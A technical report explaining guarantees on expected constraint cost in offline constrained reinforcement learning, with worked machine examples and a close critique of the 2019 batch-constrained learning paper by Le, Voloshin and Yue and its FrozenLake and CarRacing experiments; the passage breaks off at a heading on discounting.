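# Guarantees on expected constraint cost in offline constrained reinforcement learning

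## The problem: learning under a cost limit from logged data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose a sequence of actions that earns as much reward as possible. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost and a limit on that cost. In the offline version, the program must learn from a fixed log of decisions made by people or earlier software, without experimenting. Its task is to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns high reward and keeps the cost within the limit. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives adaptive clinical trials and online education as typical uses. Accurate simulators of patients and students are hard to build, and trying poor decisions on real people can harm them.

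The learned policy has not yet been run, so researchers can't measure its cost directly. Instead, they prove a bound on the cost under assumptions about the logged data and the functions the algorithm fits to that data.

### The decision problem

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each step the system is in a state s, the policy picks an action a, and the system moves to a next state s' with probability P(s' | s, a). The step brings a reward r(s, a) and a cost c(s, a), both between 0 and 1. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. A discount factor γ below 1 shrinks whatever happens at step t by γ^t, so that totals stay finite. Two numbers then describe a policy:

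J_r(π) = E_π( Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) )

J_c(π) = E_π( Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t) )

E_π is the average over many runs of π. The problem is to maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ τ, where τ is the threshold. If there are several costs, each has its own threshold. Since a step costs at most 1, J_c(π) lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), and only a τ inside that range restricts the choice of π. The limit applies to the average cost, so individual runs may exceed it.

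Suppose a machine is either cool or hot. Running it earns a reward of 1 and leaves it hot at the next step. Resting it earns nothing and leaves it cool. Only running it while hot has a cost, which is 1. The machine starts cool, and γ is 1/2, which is unrealistically low but keeps the arithmetic short. A policy that always runs the machine has J_r = 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 and J_c = 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1. A careful policy, which runs the machine when cool and rests it when hot, has J_r = 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 and J_c = 0. If τ is 1/4, only the careful policy of these two meets the limit.

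### The log

Offline, the learner does not know P. It has n logged tuples (s, a, s', r, c), each containing a state, the action taken there, the next state, the reward and the cost. The policy that produced them is the behaviour policy. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) allows the log to come from several behaviour policies, which may have broken the cost limit, so copying them may break it too. Some later papers leave r and c out of the tuples. For instance, *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Li and Tewari, 2023) assumes that the learner knows both functions and lacks only P.

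Most of the theory assumes that tuples are drawn independently, with (s, a) drawn from a fixed data distribution d^D and then s' from P. Real logs consist of trajectories, in which each tuple starts in the state where the last one ended. Jiang and Xie call independence a standard simplification. Without it, an analysis has to account for the dependence between neighbouring tuples, and a thousand steps from one long run can hold much less information than a thousand independent draws.

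Checking whether a policy meets the limit is a hard estimation problem. Le and colleagues point out that in ordinary classification, one can check a constraint by passing the training data through the classifier. Here the data come from the behaviour policy, so one has to estimate J_c(π) for a different policy π. This is called off-policy evaluation, and every guarantee in this field contains some version of it.

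### Occupancy and the linear program

The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair:

d^π(s, a) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr_π(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The factor (1−γ) makes the frequencies add up to 1. Grouping the terms of J_c(π) by state-action pair, instead of by time step, gives

(1−γ) J_c(π) = Σ_{s,a} d^π(s, a) c(s, a)

The right-hand side is linear in d^π, and the same holds for reward. This is useful because J_c is a complicated function of the action probabilities π(a | s), while in terms of occupancies it is only a weighted sum. The possible occupancy measures also have a simple description. They are the non-negative d that satisfy, for every state s, the Bellman flow equation

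Σ_a d(s, a) = (1−γ) d_0(s) + γ Σ_{s',a'} P(s | s', a') d(s', a')

where d_0 is the distribution of the starting state. The weight on a state equals the weight that starts there plus the weight that flows in from elsewhere. As *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) notes, this condition is both necessary and sufficient.

A CMDP is therefore a linear program that maximises Σ d·r over non-negative d, subject to the flow equations and Σ d·c ≤ (1−γ)τ. Dividing each d(s, a) in the solution by the total weight on s gives a policy. Eitan Altman developed much of this theory. His *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* extends the linear program to countably many states and actions. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post that draws on his book, derives the finite case in a few lines.

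### Reweighting the log

The flow equations contain P, so an offline learner cannot write the program down exactly. It can, however, rewrite expected cost as an average over the log. The density ratio compares how often π visits a pair with how often the pair turns up in the data:

w^π(s, a) = d^π(s, a) / d^D(s, a)

Multiplying and dividing by d^D in the sum for expected cost gives (1−γ) J_c(π) = E_D( w^π(s, a) c(s, a) ), where E_D is the average over the data distribution and w^π(s, a) is the weight on each logged cost.

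Suppose the machine's past operator chose each action by tossing a fair coin, and the log's 800 tuples are distributed exactly according to that operator's occupancy measure. The table compares the log with the always-run policy.

| State, action | Tuples | Share of log | Occupancy under always-run | Density ratio | Logged cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cool, run | 300 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 4/3 | 0 |
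| cool, rest | 300 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| hot, run | 100 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| hot, rest | 100 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plain average of the logged costs is 100/800 = 0.125, which reflects the operator's own policy. Reweighting counts each of the 100 costly tuples four times, which raises the average to 400/800 = 0.5. Dividing this by 1−γ gives J_c = 1, the correct value for a policy the operator never followed.

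If a cautious operator instead tosses the coin when the machine is cool and always rests it when hot, the 800 tuples fall into 320 of (cool, run), 320 of (cool, rest), 160 of (hot, rest) and none of (hot, run). Every logged cost is 0, so the reweighted average is 0 under any weights, while the true value for always-run is 0.5. The density ratio at (hot, run) is 0.5 divided by 0, which Jiang and Xie set to infinity by convention. Eight million tuples from the same operator would give the same wrong answer. Knowing the cost function would not fix this, because the log doesn't record whether running a hot machine keeps it hot, which would give always-run J_c = 1, or cools it, which would give J_c = 1/2 + 1/8 + … = 2/3.

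An older method reweights whole trajectories by multiplying the ratios π(a | s)/π_D(a | s) over all steps, where π_D is the behaviour policy. With data from the coin-tossing operator, the product for always-run doubles at each step and reaches about a million after twenty steps. Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon. The density ratio never exceeds 4 in the same problem, because it compares how often the policies visit each state, regardless of the route taken. However, d^π depends on the unknown P, so the learner has to estimate the density ratio or use a method that avoids it.

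### The Lagrangian, and why policies are mixed

Most algorithms handle the limit by putting a price on cost. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ ( J_c(π) − τ ), with λ ≥ 0

and λ is the dual variable. For a fixed λ, maximising L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc, which existing methods can attack. A primal-dual method alternates: it improves the policy at the current price, then raises the price if the policy's estimated cost is above τ and lowers it if the cost is below. Le and colleagues describe this as a game between a policy player and a price player.

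The constrained optimum is the value of a game in which the policy is chosen first to maximise the Lagrangian and the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is chosen second to minimise it, since an unbounded λ can make the value of any policy that breaks the cost limit arbitrarily low. The algorithms need the reverse order to give the same value, so that they can solve the constrained problem by solving problems with λ fixed. This property, called strong duality, can fail if policies may not randomise. With τ = 1/4, the best deterministic policy for the machine within the limit is the careful one, with reward 4/3. In the reverse order, always-run scores 2 − (3/4)λ and the careful policy scores 4/3 + λ/4. The larger of the two scores is smallest at λ = 2/3, where both equal 3/2, so the two orders differ by 1/6.

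A mixture policy closes the gap. It picks always-run with probability 1/4 or the careful policy with probability 3/4, then follows that policy for the whole run. Its expected cost is exactly 1/4 and its expected reward is 3/2. In general, mixing policies averages their occupancy measures, so L becomes linear in the mixing weights as well as in λ. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the two players can then move in either order without changing the value of the game. This is why Le and colleagues and Hong and colleagues both search over the convex hull of their policy class, meaning all mixtures of its members.

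A policy that randomises afresh at each step can achieve the same result. In the machine example, it would always run the machine when cool and run it with probability 1/3 when hot. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that every occupancy measure can be produced by such a policy, though a restricted class, such as neural networks of a certain size, may not contain that policy. Deciding whether some deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, according to the same post, whereas with randomised policies the question is a linear feasibility problem.

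Knowing the right multiplier λ is not enough to determine the right policy. At λ = 2/3, always-run scores 3/2, the same as the mixture, but its cost is four times the threshold. Primal-dual methods therefore usually return a mixture of the policies from all their iterations. The bound on cost applies to that mixture as a whole, so a user who draws one policy from it and uses only that policy from then on may draw always-run and exceed the threshold.

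The Slater margin φ is the amount of slack in the problem: some policy π̄ has J_c(π̄) ≤ τ − φ with φ > 0. Textbook statements use this condition to get strong duality, as *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2023) does. Strictly, a finite CMDP does not need it for that, because strong duality holds for every feasible linear program with a finite optimum. What the margin adds is a ceiling on the price. At the optimal price λ⋆ no policy scores above the constrained optimum J_r(π⋆), and π̄ scores at least J_r(π̄) + λ⋆φ, so

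λ⋆ ≤ ( J_r(π⋆) − J_r(π̄) ) / φ ≤ 1 / ( (1−γ) φ )

For the machine, with the careful policy as π̄, the first bound is (3/2 − 4/3)/(1/4) = 2/3, which is exact. The bound on λ limits how far an algorithm has to search. It also affects how much data is needed, because the Lagrangian multiplies any error in the cost estimate by λ, so a problem with little slack tends to need a larger log. If the problem is only known to be feasible, Hong and colleagues suggest loosening the threshold slightly to create a margin.

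### Coverage, realizability and completeness

The cautious operator's log failed because it did not cover the policy in question. The concentrability coefficient measures coverage by the largest density ratio:

C^π = max_{s,a} d^π(s, a) / d^D(s, a)

For the always-run policy, it is 4 with the coin-tossing operator's log and infinite with the cautious operator's. For the careful policy, it is only 5/3 with the cautious operator's log, so that log is good for evaluating the policy. Hong and colleagues instead use the root mean square of the density ratio over the data, which one or two rare pairs inflate less.

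All-policy coverage requires a finite bound on C^π for every candidate policy, which is a strong assumption for data that were not collected to satisfy it. In Jiang and Xie's example of a branching tree, each path is a policy. With |A| actions and H steps, some policy has a coefficient of at least |A|^H, whatever the data distribution. Single-policy coverage requires the bound for only one good policy. Algorithms that need only this condition usually use pessimism, estimating reward low and cost high where data are scarce.

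The other assumptions concern function approximation. With too many states to tabulate, an algorithm picks its estimates from a class F of functions, such as the outputs of a neural network. The function it needs for cost is Q_c^π(s, a), the expected discounted cost of taking action a in state s and following π from then on. Realizability means that the class contains it:

Q_c^π ∈ F for every candidate policy π

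Bellman completeness is a condition on the class as a whole. The Bellman operator T^π takes a guess f about future cost and returns the cost of one step plus the discounted guess for the next state, (T^π f)(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E( f(s', π) ), where f(s', π) averages f over the actions of π in s'. Completeness means that this operation never leads out of the class:

T^π f ∈ F for every f ∈ F

This odd condition arises because common methods start from a guess and apply T^π repeatedly, each time by fitting a regression to the log. If the true solution to one of those regressions lies outside F, the error carries into the next. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in which the procedure diverges even with infinite data, exact fitting and a one-parameter class that contains the correct function.

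Enlarging F can break completeness. Let F contain only Q_c^π for the always-run policy. T^π leaves that function unchanged, so F is complete. Now add the function that is zero everywhere. T^π maps it to c, which equals neither function, so F is no longer complete even though it still contains Q_c^π. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts this as a drawback of the assumption, since one extra function should hardly make learning harder. It also means that a bigger model, the usual remedy for a poor fit, may violate the assumption.

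Coverage and completeness come together in a single identity. If f is an estimate of Q_c^π, the error in the resulting estimate of J_c(π) equals the average of f − T^π f over d^π, divided by (1−γ). The log controls the size of f − T^π f over d^D, and concentrability carries that control across to d^π. For a finite class F and one standard estimator, Jiang and Xie arrive at an error, with costs between 0 and 1, of at most a constant times

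(1/(1−γ)²) · √( C^π log(|F|/δ) / n )

with probability at least 1−δ. Halving the error takes four times the data. With γ = 0.99 the leading factor is 10,000, and with C^π infinite the bound is empty.

### What a guarantee states

The theorems mostly share one form. Given a log of n tuples, with n large enough, an algorithm returns a policy π̂ such that, with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the log,

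J_r(π̂) ≥ J_r(π⋆) − ε and J_c(π̂) ≤ τ + ε

Here π⋆ is the best policy that respects the threshold, usually among those in the class the algorithm searches. The first inequality limits how much less reward π̂ earns than π⋆. The second makes π̂ near-feasible, meaning that its expected cost may exceed the threshold by at most ε. The required n typically grows as 1/ε², and also increases with the concentrability coefficient, the size of the function class and 1/(1−γ). In the main theorem of Hong and colleagues, it also grows as 1/φ².

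Papers use different units, and the difference can be large. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) multiplies every total by (1−γ) and requires certain rewards to stay above a threshold, whereas other papers require costs to stay below a threshold. Defining cost as 1 minus such a reward converts the result to the form above, and an error of ε in the paper's units becomes an error of ε/(1−γ) on J_c. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in those units allows J_c to exceed its threshold by 1.

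The symbols δ and τ limit different kinds of failure. δ limits the probability of drawing a dataset that leads the algorithm to a policy that misses the bounds. If δ is 0.05, then out of many logs drawn in the same way, at most one in twenty leads to such a policy, and the theorem does not limit how badly that policy behaves. τ is the cost limit set by the designer, and with any other log the learned policy can still incur an average cost of up to τ + ε per run. If the cost is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, that average limits how often catastrophes happen. Collecting more data can reduce δ and ε but does not change τ.

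## 2019: the first guarantee from a fixed dataset

Le and colleagues presented the first guarantee of this form at the 2019 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They knew of no earlier work on learning under constraints from a fixed dataset. They took a 2018 method by Agarwal and colleagues for training classifiers under fairness constraints and adapted it to sequences of decisions. The resulting primal-dual method uses two regression procedures, one to find a good policy for given weights on the constraints and the other to estimate that policy's expected costs.

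They allow m constraint costs c_1, …, c_m, each with its own threshold τ_i, and write the objective as a cost to minimise. In this report the objective is a reward to maximise, which changes only the signs. Their totals omit the factor (1−γ), so J_c and τ have the same units as before.

### One round of the algorithm

A round starts with a price λ_i on each constraint. The first step is to find the best policy at those prices. For this Le and colleagues use fitted Q iteration (FQI), an existing method that turns reinforcement learning into a series of regressions. It starts from an arbitrary function f_0 in the class F. At iteration k it computes a target for every logged tuple,

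y = r − Σ_i λ_i c_i + γ max_{a'} f_{k−1}(s', a')

and takes as f_k the function in F that fits these targets with the smallest squared error. After K iterations, the new policy π_t picks the action with the highest f_K in each state.

The second step estimates the reward and each cost of π_t separately, using fitted Q evaluation (FQE), which the same paper introduced. FQE runs the same series of regressions, but with the action that π_t would take in place of the best one. For a cost c the target is

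y = c + γ f_{k−1}(s', π_t(s'))

and the average of f_K(s, π_t(s)) over starting states is the estimate Ĵ_c(π_t). For the always-run policy in the machine example, with the coin-tossing operator's log and f_0 = 0, successive iterations give estimates of 0, 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8, which approach the true value of 1. FQE needs neither density ratios nor the behaviour policy's action probabilities.

The third step updates the Lagrange multipliers λ_i by exponentiated gradient, a standard online learning method. The algorithm multiplies each λ_i by exp( η ( Ĵ_{c_i}(π_t) − τ_i ) ), where η is a step size, and then rescales all the multipliers so that they add up to a fixed total B. A dummy constraint, which every policy satisfies, takes up whatever part of B the real constraints don't need. The exponent has a minus sign in both the preprint and the ICML paper by Le and colleagues, but it must be a plus,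 because a minus would lower a constraint's multiplier each time a policy violated it.

In the machine example with B = 2, τ = 1/4 and exact regressions, the price starts at B/2 = 1. This is above 2/3, where the careful policy and always-run tie, so FQI returns the careful policy. Its cost is 1/4 below the threshold, so the price falls over the next rounds until it drops below 2/3. FQI then returns always-run, whose cost is 3/4 above the threshold, and the price rises three times as much (on a log scale) as it falls in a careful round. In the long run the algorithm picks always-run in one round out of four, so the average over all rounds approaches the optimal mixture.

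### When the run stops

After each round, the algorithm forms the average policy π̂, which picks uniformly at random from the policies found so far, and the average multipliers λ̂. It then estimates how much each player could still gain by deviating from the average. The multiplier player's best reply to π̂ puts the whole fixed total on the multiplier of the constraint that π̂ violates most, or on the dummy multiplier if π̂ violates none. The algorithm finds the policy player's best reply by running FQI once more at λ̂, and evaluates the result with FQE. The estimated duality gap is the difference between the values of the Lagrangian under these two replies. The algorithm stops when this gap is at most a chosen tolerance ω.

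Exponentiated gradient has low regret, meaning that over many rounds its average payoff comes close to that of the best fixed prices in hindsight. Since the policy player responds to every price with the best policy it can find, the two averages approach an equilibrium. After T rounds, Le and colleagues show, the estimated gap is at most

2B log(m+1) / (ηT) + 2ηBG²

The first term shrinks with more rounds and the second with smaller steps. Setting η = ω/(4G²B) makes each of them ω/2 after

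16 B² G² log(m+1) / ω²

rounds. The number of constraints enters only through a logarithm, which is why the paper prefers this update to ordinary gradient steps, whose regret grows with √m.

The paper defines G as the largest constraint cost of a single step, but the Lagrange multiplier update uses total costs, so the bound holds only if G is at least as large as any total. The appendix makes the same correction for the objective by redefining the bound C as the single-step bound divided by 1−γ. From here on, C and G are bounds on totals, and C is unrelated to the concentrability coefficient C^π. With step costs of up to 1 and γ = 0.99, G is 100, and the number of rounds is 10,000 times what the single-step definition gives.

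### The error of fitted Q evaluation

The gap is only an estimate, so the guarantee depends on how far Ĵ_c can be from J_c. Let e_k = f_k − T^π f_{k−1} be the error of the k-th regression. Since Q_c^π is unchanged by T^π,

Q_c^π − f_k = γ P^π ( Q_c^π − f_{k−1} ) − e_k

where P^π averages a function over the next state and the action that π takes there. Applying this K times shows that a regression error made j iterations before the end counts with weight γ^j, at the state-action pairs that π reaches after j steps. The regressions keep the errors small on average over the log. A coverage coefficient β, defined below, carries that over to the pairs that π reaches.

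The resulting theorem holds for one policy and one cost. With probability at least 1−δ,

| Ĵ_c(π) − J_c(π) | ≤ ( √γ / (1−γ)^{3/2} ) · ( √β (2d + ε_fit) + 2γ^{K/2} G / √(1−γ) )

Here ε_fit is the accuracy of a single regression. The inherent Bellman error d measures how far outside F the operator T^π can take a function of F, and it is zero under Bellman completeness. The last term comes from the arbitrary starting function and fades as K grows. The required number of tuples is of the order of

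( G⁴ / ε_fit² ) · ( log(K/δ) + dim_F log(G²/ε_fit²) + log dim_F )

where dim_F is the pseudo-dimension, a measure of the size of F that also works for infinite classes. For a network of rectified linear units with W weights and L layers, it grows at most as W L log W.

Earlier analyses of related methods, such as one by Munos and Szepesvári in 2008, required data in proportion to 1/ε_fit⁴. Le and colleagues reduce this to 1/ε_fit², which is a contribution in itself, and prove the same rate for FQI, with a larger leading factor of 2γ/(1−γ)³.

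The bound is still very loose for long horizons. With γ = 0.99 and step costs of up to 1, J_c lies between 0 and 100. Even with completeness and the best possible coverage, β = 1, reducing the first part of the error to 1 requires an ε_fit of about 0.001. With the constant from the appendix, 24 × 214, the theorem then requires more than 5 × 10^17 tuples, before accounting for the logarithms and the pseudo-dimension. Reducing the last term to 1 takes about 2,900 regressions. Worst-case constants usually overstate what a method needs in practice, so the scaling is more informative. For a fixed error in J_c, n grows as 1/(1−γ)^7, compared with 1/(1−γ)^4 in the more recent bound that Jiang and Xie give for a finite class.

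### Coverage over all sequences of policies

The end-to-end theorem rests on two assumptions, and the first concerns coverage. Let β(m) be the largest density ratio that any sequence of m policies can produce after m steps, where the sequence may switch policy at every step. (This m counts steps, not constraints.) The coefficient is a weighted average of these ratios,

β = (1−γ)² Σ_{m≥1} m γ^{m−1} β(m)

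with weights that add up to 1. The assumption is that β is finite. This is stronger than all-policy coverage as defined earlier, which takes the policies one at a time and averages each one's visits over the whole run.

The sequences come from FQI, where each iteration has its own greedy policy. A regression error in an early iteration passes through the policies of all later iterations before it reaches the final iteration. FQE uses the same policy throughout, so it needs only that policy's ratios. According to the appendix, the assumption is stronger than the FQE proof requires.

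In the machine example, for any step from the second on, some sequence is certain to run a hot machine at that step. That pair makes up an eighth of the coin-tossing operator's log, so the ratio is 8, whereas C^π for always-run was 4. With the cautious operator's log, β is infinite. By Le and colleagues' definition, this happens whenever a pair that some sequence can reach has zero weight in the log, although they write that β is finite for any finite decision process.

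β is at most LM if no policy can visit any state more than L times as often as the log does and the behaviour policy takes every action with probability above 1/M. The paper's example of what can go wrong is a combination lock with N states in a row and a reward only in the last. The "forward" action moves one state ahead, and the "reset" action returns to the start. If the behaviour policy picks "reset" with at least some fixed probability in every state, the number of trajectories needed to learn or evaluate the policy "always forward" grows exponentially with N. If a fair coin toss chooses each action and N = 20, about one attempt in 524,000 (2^19) gets from the first state to the last without a reset.

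### Completeness at every price

The second assumption is Bellman completeness, both for the operator T^π of every policy π that the algorithm evaluates and for the corresponding operator with a maximum over actions, which FQI uses. Both operators include the reward or cost of the current step. In FQI, this reward is r − Σ λ_i c_i, which changes from round to round, so F must be complete for every λ that occurs during the run.

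Le and colleagues point out that the inherent Bellman error can't be estimated in general, so a user can't check from the log whether it is small. In their preprint, they add that a sufficiently rich class can make the error arbitrarily small but requires more data. In the ICML version, they only assume that such a class exists. This caution is justified because adding a function to F can also break completeness. In 2023, Hong and colleagues replaced the completeness assumption with realizability for the constrained problem.

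### The end-to-end bound and its misprinted slack

Write ε_FQI for the error of the policy that FQI finds and ε_FQE for the error of an FQE estimate. With probability at least 1−δ, the reward of the returned mixture satisfies

J_r(π̂) ≥ J_r(π⋆) − ω − ε_FQI − (2+B) ε_FQE

The factor B appears because the Lagrangian multiplies errors in cost by prices that can be as high as B. Inserting the two regression bounds gives the theorem's final form, in which the loss of reward is at most

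ω + ( (4+B)γ / (1−γ)³ ) · ( √β ε_fit + 2γ^{K/2} V )

where V = C + BG bounds the combined total of reward and priced costs. The required n now grows as V⁴/ε_fit².

For each constraint, the corrected bound is

J_c(π̂) ≤ τ + 2(C+ω)/B + ( √γ / (1−γ)^{3/2} ) · ( √β ε_fit + 2γ^{K/2} V / √(1−γ) )

The policy nearly satisfies the constraints, and the bound on its violation has two parts. The term 2(C+ω)/B arises because the Lagrange multipliers are bounded, and the last term is the error of fitted Q evaluation (FQE).

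Both the preprint and the ICML paper by Le and colleagues print the middle term as 2(V+ω)/B. Since V = C + BG, that equals 2G + 2(C+ω)/B, which never falls below 2G however large B is. No policy's total cost exceeds G, so every policy satisfies the printed inequality and it guarantees nothing. The error doesn't affect the result, because a lemma in the appendix proves the bound with C in place of V. The last step of the theorem's proof replaces C with the larger V, which is valid but unnecessary.

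The argument behind the lemma is short. Suppose that π̂ exceeds some threshold by x, according to the estimates. The price player can put the whole budget on that constraint, which lowers the Lagrangian to Ĵ_r(π̂) − Bx. The policy player can achieve at least Ĵ_r(π) at the average prices with any policy π that meets the thresholds. The gap between these values is at most ω, so

x ≤ ( ω + Ĵ_r(π̂) − Ĵ_r(π) ) / B

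If rewards are non-negative, two policies' rewards differ by at most C, so x ≤ (C+ω)/B. This is half the lemma's bound, because the lemma's proof uses a third value of the Lagrangian as an extra intermediate step.

Reducing the excess by halving 2(C+ω)/B requires doubling the budget B. This takes four times as many rounds and, once BG dominates V, sixteen times as many tuples for the same ε_fit. When B is large, it also nearly doubles the factor in front of the reward error.

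The Slater margin allows a better bound. Le and colleagues assume that the margin is positive but make no use of its size. At the optimal price λ⋆, no policy scores above the constrained optimum, so with one constraint a policy that exceeds the threshold by x can gain at most λ⋆x in reward over π⋆. If the estimates are exact, putting this into the inequality above gives

x ≤ ω / (B − λ⋆)

for any B above λ⋆. For the machine, C is 2 and λ⋆ is 2/3. With B = 2 the lemma allows an excess of 2 + ω, which is more than any policy can cost, whereas this bound allows only (3/4)ω. A moderate budget is therefore enough when the margin is known, and a lower ω does the rest.

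Some steps in the proof need repair. The lemma assumes that some policy meets the thresholds according to the estimates, which can fail if the true problem has little slack. It also treats the policy player's best reply as exact, although FQI and FQE only approximate it. The regression proof treats f_{k−1} as fixed, even though the algorithm fitted it to the same tuples, and the end-to-end proof applies a bound for one fixed policy to T policies learned from the log. A bound that holds for all functions and policies in the classes at once would fix the last two problems but raise the required n.

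### FrozenLake and CarRacing

Le and colleagues tested the algorithm on two simulated tasks and ran the learned policies to measure their true reward and costs. One task, FrozenLake, is an 8 × 8 grid where an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or steps into one of several holes. The dataset has 5,000 trajectories from a behaviour policy that, according to the appendix, acted at random 95% of the time and otherwise followed a trained model. Stepping into a hole costs 1, and the paper interprets the threshold, τ = 0.1, as an acceptable probability of failure. The threshold is about 75% of the behaviour policy's cost.

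The mixture met the constraint throughout the run. Its performance on the main objective converged to that of an online algorithm trained without a constraint, and it did better than the behaviour policy on both measures. This is an easy test of constrained learning because a policy that falls into a hole also fails to reach the goal. Reward and safety therefore hardly conflict, and the constrained policy lost almost no reward.

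The experiment also used settings far from those in the theory, with B = 30 and η = 50. With G = 1 and a tolerance of ω = 0.1, the convergence theorem prescribes a step size of about 0.0008 and allows for about a million rounds. With η = 50, its bound on the gap never falls below 3,000. The measured gap still fell quickly towards zero, so the method worked well even though the convergence bound was too loose to be useful. The budget term is more informative. With C = 1 and a small ω, 2(C+ω)/B is about 0.07, so the cost could reach 0.17, apart from estimation error. The printed form would allow an excess of more than 2, although the cost cannot exceed 1.

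CarRacing is a harder task, with a 96 × 96 colour image as input and twelve possible combinations of steering, gas and brake. The car earns reward for each new tile of track and loses a little at every time step. One constraint limits the discounted number of braking actions, and the other limits the distance from the centre of the lane. Both thresholds are 75% of the cost of DDQN, an online deep reinforcement learning method trained on the task without constraints. Randomised versions of the DDQN policy produced the log of about 94,000 transitions. These make up about 1,500 trajectories according to the preprint and about 5,000 according to the ICML paper by Le and colleagues.

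These aims conflict because driving fast encourages cutting corners and braking often. The first few mixtures violated the braking constraint. Later ones met both constraints and earned about as much reward as the unconstrained DDQN policy.

The paper also tested a simpler approach, which sets the constraints' penalty weights by hand and learns one policy with those weights. A grid search over the weights used FQI and an older method, least-squares policy iteration. About 10% of the resulting policies met both constraints, all learned with FQI. Small changes in the weights led to large changes in cost. Such a search also becomes impractical as constraints are added, because the number of weight combinations grows exponentially.

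### Fitted Q evaluation against other estimators

Le and colleagues also tested FQE separately, because the guarantee depends on it. They estimated the constraint cost of one policy in each task from random subsets of 10% to 100% of the logged transitions, with 30 trials at each size. They compared FQE with per-decision importance sampling, which reweights logged trajectories by ratios of action probabilities, and with two doubly robust estimators, which combine such weights with a learned model of the environment.

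In FrozenLake, FQE did about as well as the doubly robust estimators, and its estimates converged to the true cost as the subsets grew. In CarRacing, it was much more accurate than all three alternatives. Le and colleagues explain in the appendix why the others failed. The policy under evaluation was deterministic, so a single logged action that differed from its choice reduced the weight of everything after it to zero. With trajectories of up to 469 steps, importance sampling typically returned an estimate of 0. This error is dangerous for a constraint cost because an estimate of 0 looks like perfect compliance. Replacing the policy with a slightly random version helped little.

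The doubly robust estimators needed a model that could predict future images. The team compressed each image to 32 numbers and trained a recurrent network on a separate dataset, but the network predicted poorly beyond a few steps. The comparison therefore shows that FQE can work where building a good model is difficult, but not that it would beat a doubly robust estimator with a good model. A chapter of Le's doctoral thesis, *New Frameworks for Structured Policy Learning* (2020), later compares estimators across several environments and includes a decision tree for choosing among them.

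### The cost of a mixture is an average

The algorithm returns a mixture of the policies π_1, …, π_T with equal weight. The bound on J_c(π̂) limits their average cost, so a single policy can far exceed the threshold. If nine policies have cost 0 and one has cost 1, the mixture has cost 0.1 and meets the FrozenLake threshold exactly, although one of its policies is certain to step into a hole immediately.

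Because costs are not negative, at most a fraction 1/k of the components in a mixture that meets τ can have a cost of kτ or more. The example reaches this limit at k = 10. A user who draws a new component for every run gets the promised average, but a user who draws once and installs that policy permanently has, in the example, a one-in-ten chance of a system that fails every time.

The CarRacing mixture had some spread of this kind. Le and colleagues report in their appendix that its individual policies met the constraints "almost always". Policies from the early rounds, when the mixture still broke the braking constraint, have the same weight as later ones.

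Many users would want a single policy. Le and colleagues suggest choosing the best component according to its FQE estimates. With one constraint, this can preserve the bound on cost. If the average estimated cost is at most τ, some component has an estimated cost of at most τ, and its true cost is at most τ plus the error of FQE. The bound on that error must hold for all T components at once, because choosing the lowest of many estimates favours the ones that are too low.

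The bound on reward doesn't carry over from the mixture to a single component. In the machine example, the only component within the limit is the careful policy, which earns 4/3 instead of the mixture's 3/2. The reward can even fall to zero. Suppose one policy has reward 1 and cost 1, the other has reward 0 and cost 0, and τ is 0.9. The best mixture earns 0.9, but the only component within the limit earns 0. With two constraints, there may be no component that meets both. If one policy has costs of 1 and 0, the other has costs of 0 and 1, and both thresholds are 1/2, an equal mixture meets both constraints, but each policy alone violates one.

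## How an indicator cost turns an expected-cost bound into a catastrophe probability

Le and colleagues include an example of a constraint from planning under chance constraints, which limit the probability of an event. If the cost is 1 in a set of error states and 0 in all other states, the expected cost at any moment is the probability of being in an error state, because the average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the fraction of cases in which it is 1. But J_c(π) is a discounted sum of costs over a whole run, so getting from it to the probability of a catastrophe takes two more steps.

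### From one moment to a whole run

Take a run with steps 0 to H and no discounting. Let U_t be 1 if a catastrophe happens at step t and 0 otherwise, so that N = Σ_t U_t is the number of catastrophes in the run. A run with at least one catastrophe has N ≥ 1, and a run without any has N = 0. Averaging over runs gives

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E(N)

The right-hand side is the expected cost. If a theorem bounds it by τ + ε, the probability of at least one catastrophe is also at most τ + ε.

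The two sides are equal when no run can have more than one catastrophe. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, ensure this by making error states terminal. From an error state, the process moves to an extra state where nothing more happens. That move has a cost of 1, and all others have a cost of 0. Every run therefore has a total cost of 0 or 1, and the expected total equals the probability of ending in an error state. The method also works for events that don't end a run by themselves, if the run is stopped at the first one. Geibel and Wysotzki do this for a tank that feeds a distillation column, stopping the run when the liquid level or a concentration first goes outside its set limits. A FrozenLake run also ends at the first hole.

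This bound fails with probability at most δ, when the logged data are unrepresentative. Over both the draw of the log and the run, the probability of a catastrophe is therefore at most δ + τ + ε. With τ = 0.01, ε = 0.005 and δ = 0.05, that is 0.065, most of it from δ. A designer can reduce the total by choosing δ well below τ, which takes relatively few extra tuples because the required number usually grows only with log(1/δ).

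The bound also applies to only a single run. Over M runs, the expected number of catastrophes is at most M(τ + ε), so a system that runs 1,000 times a day with a limit of 0.001 could average one catastrophe a day.

### Discounting and late catastrophes

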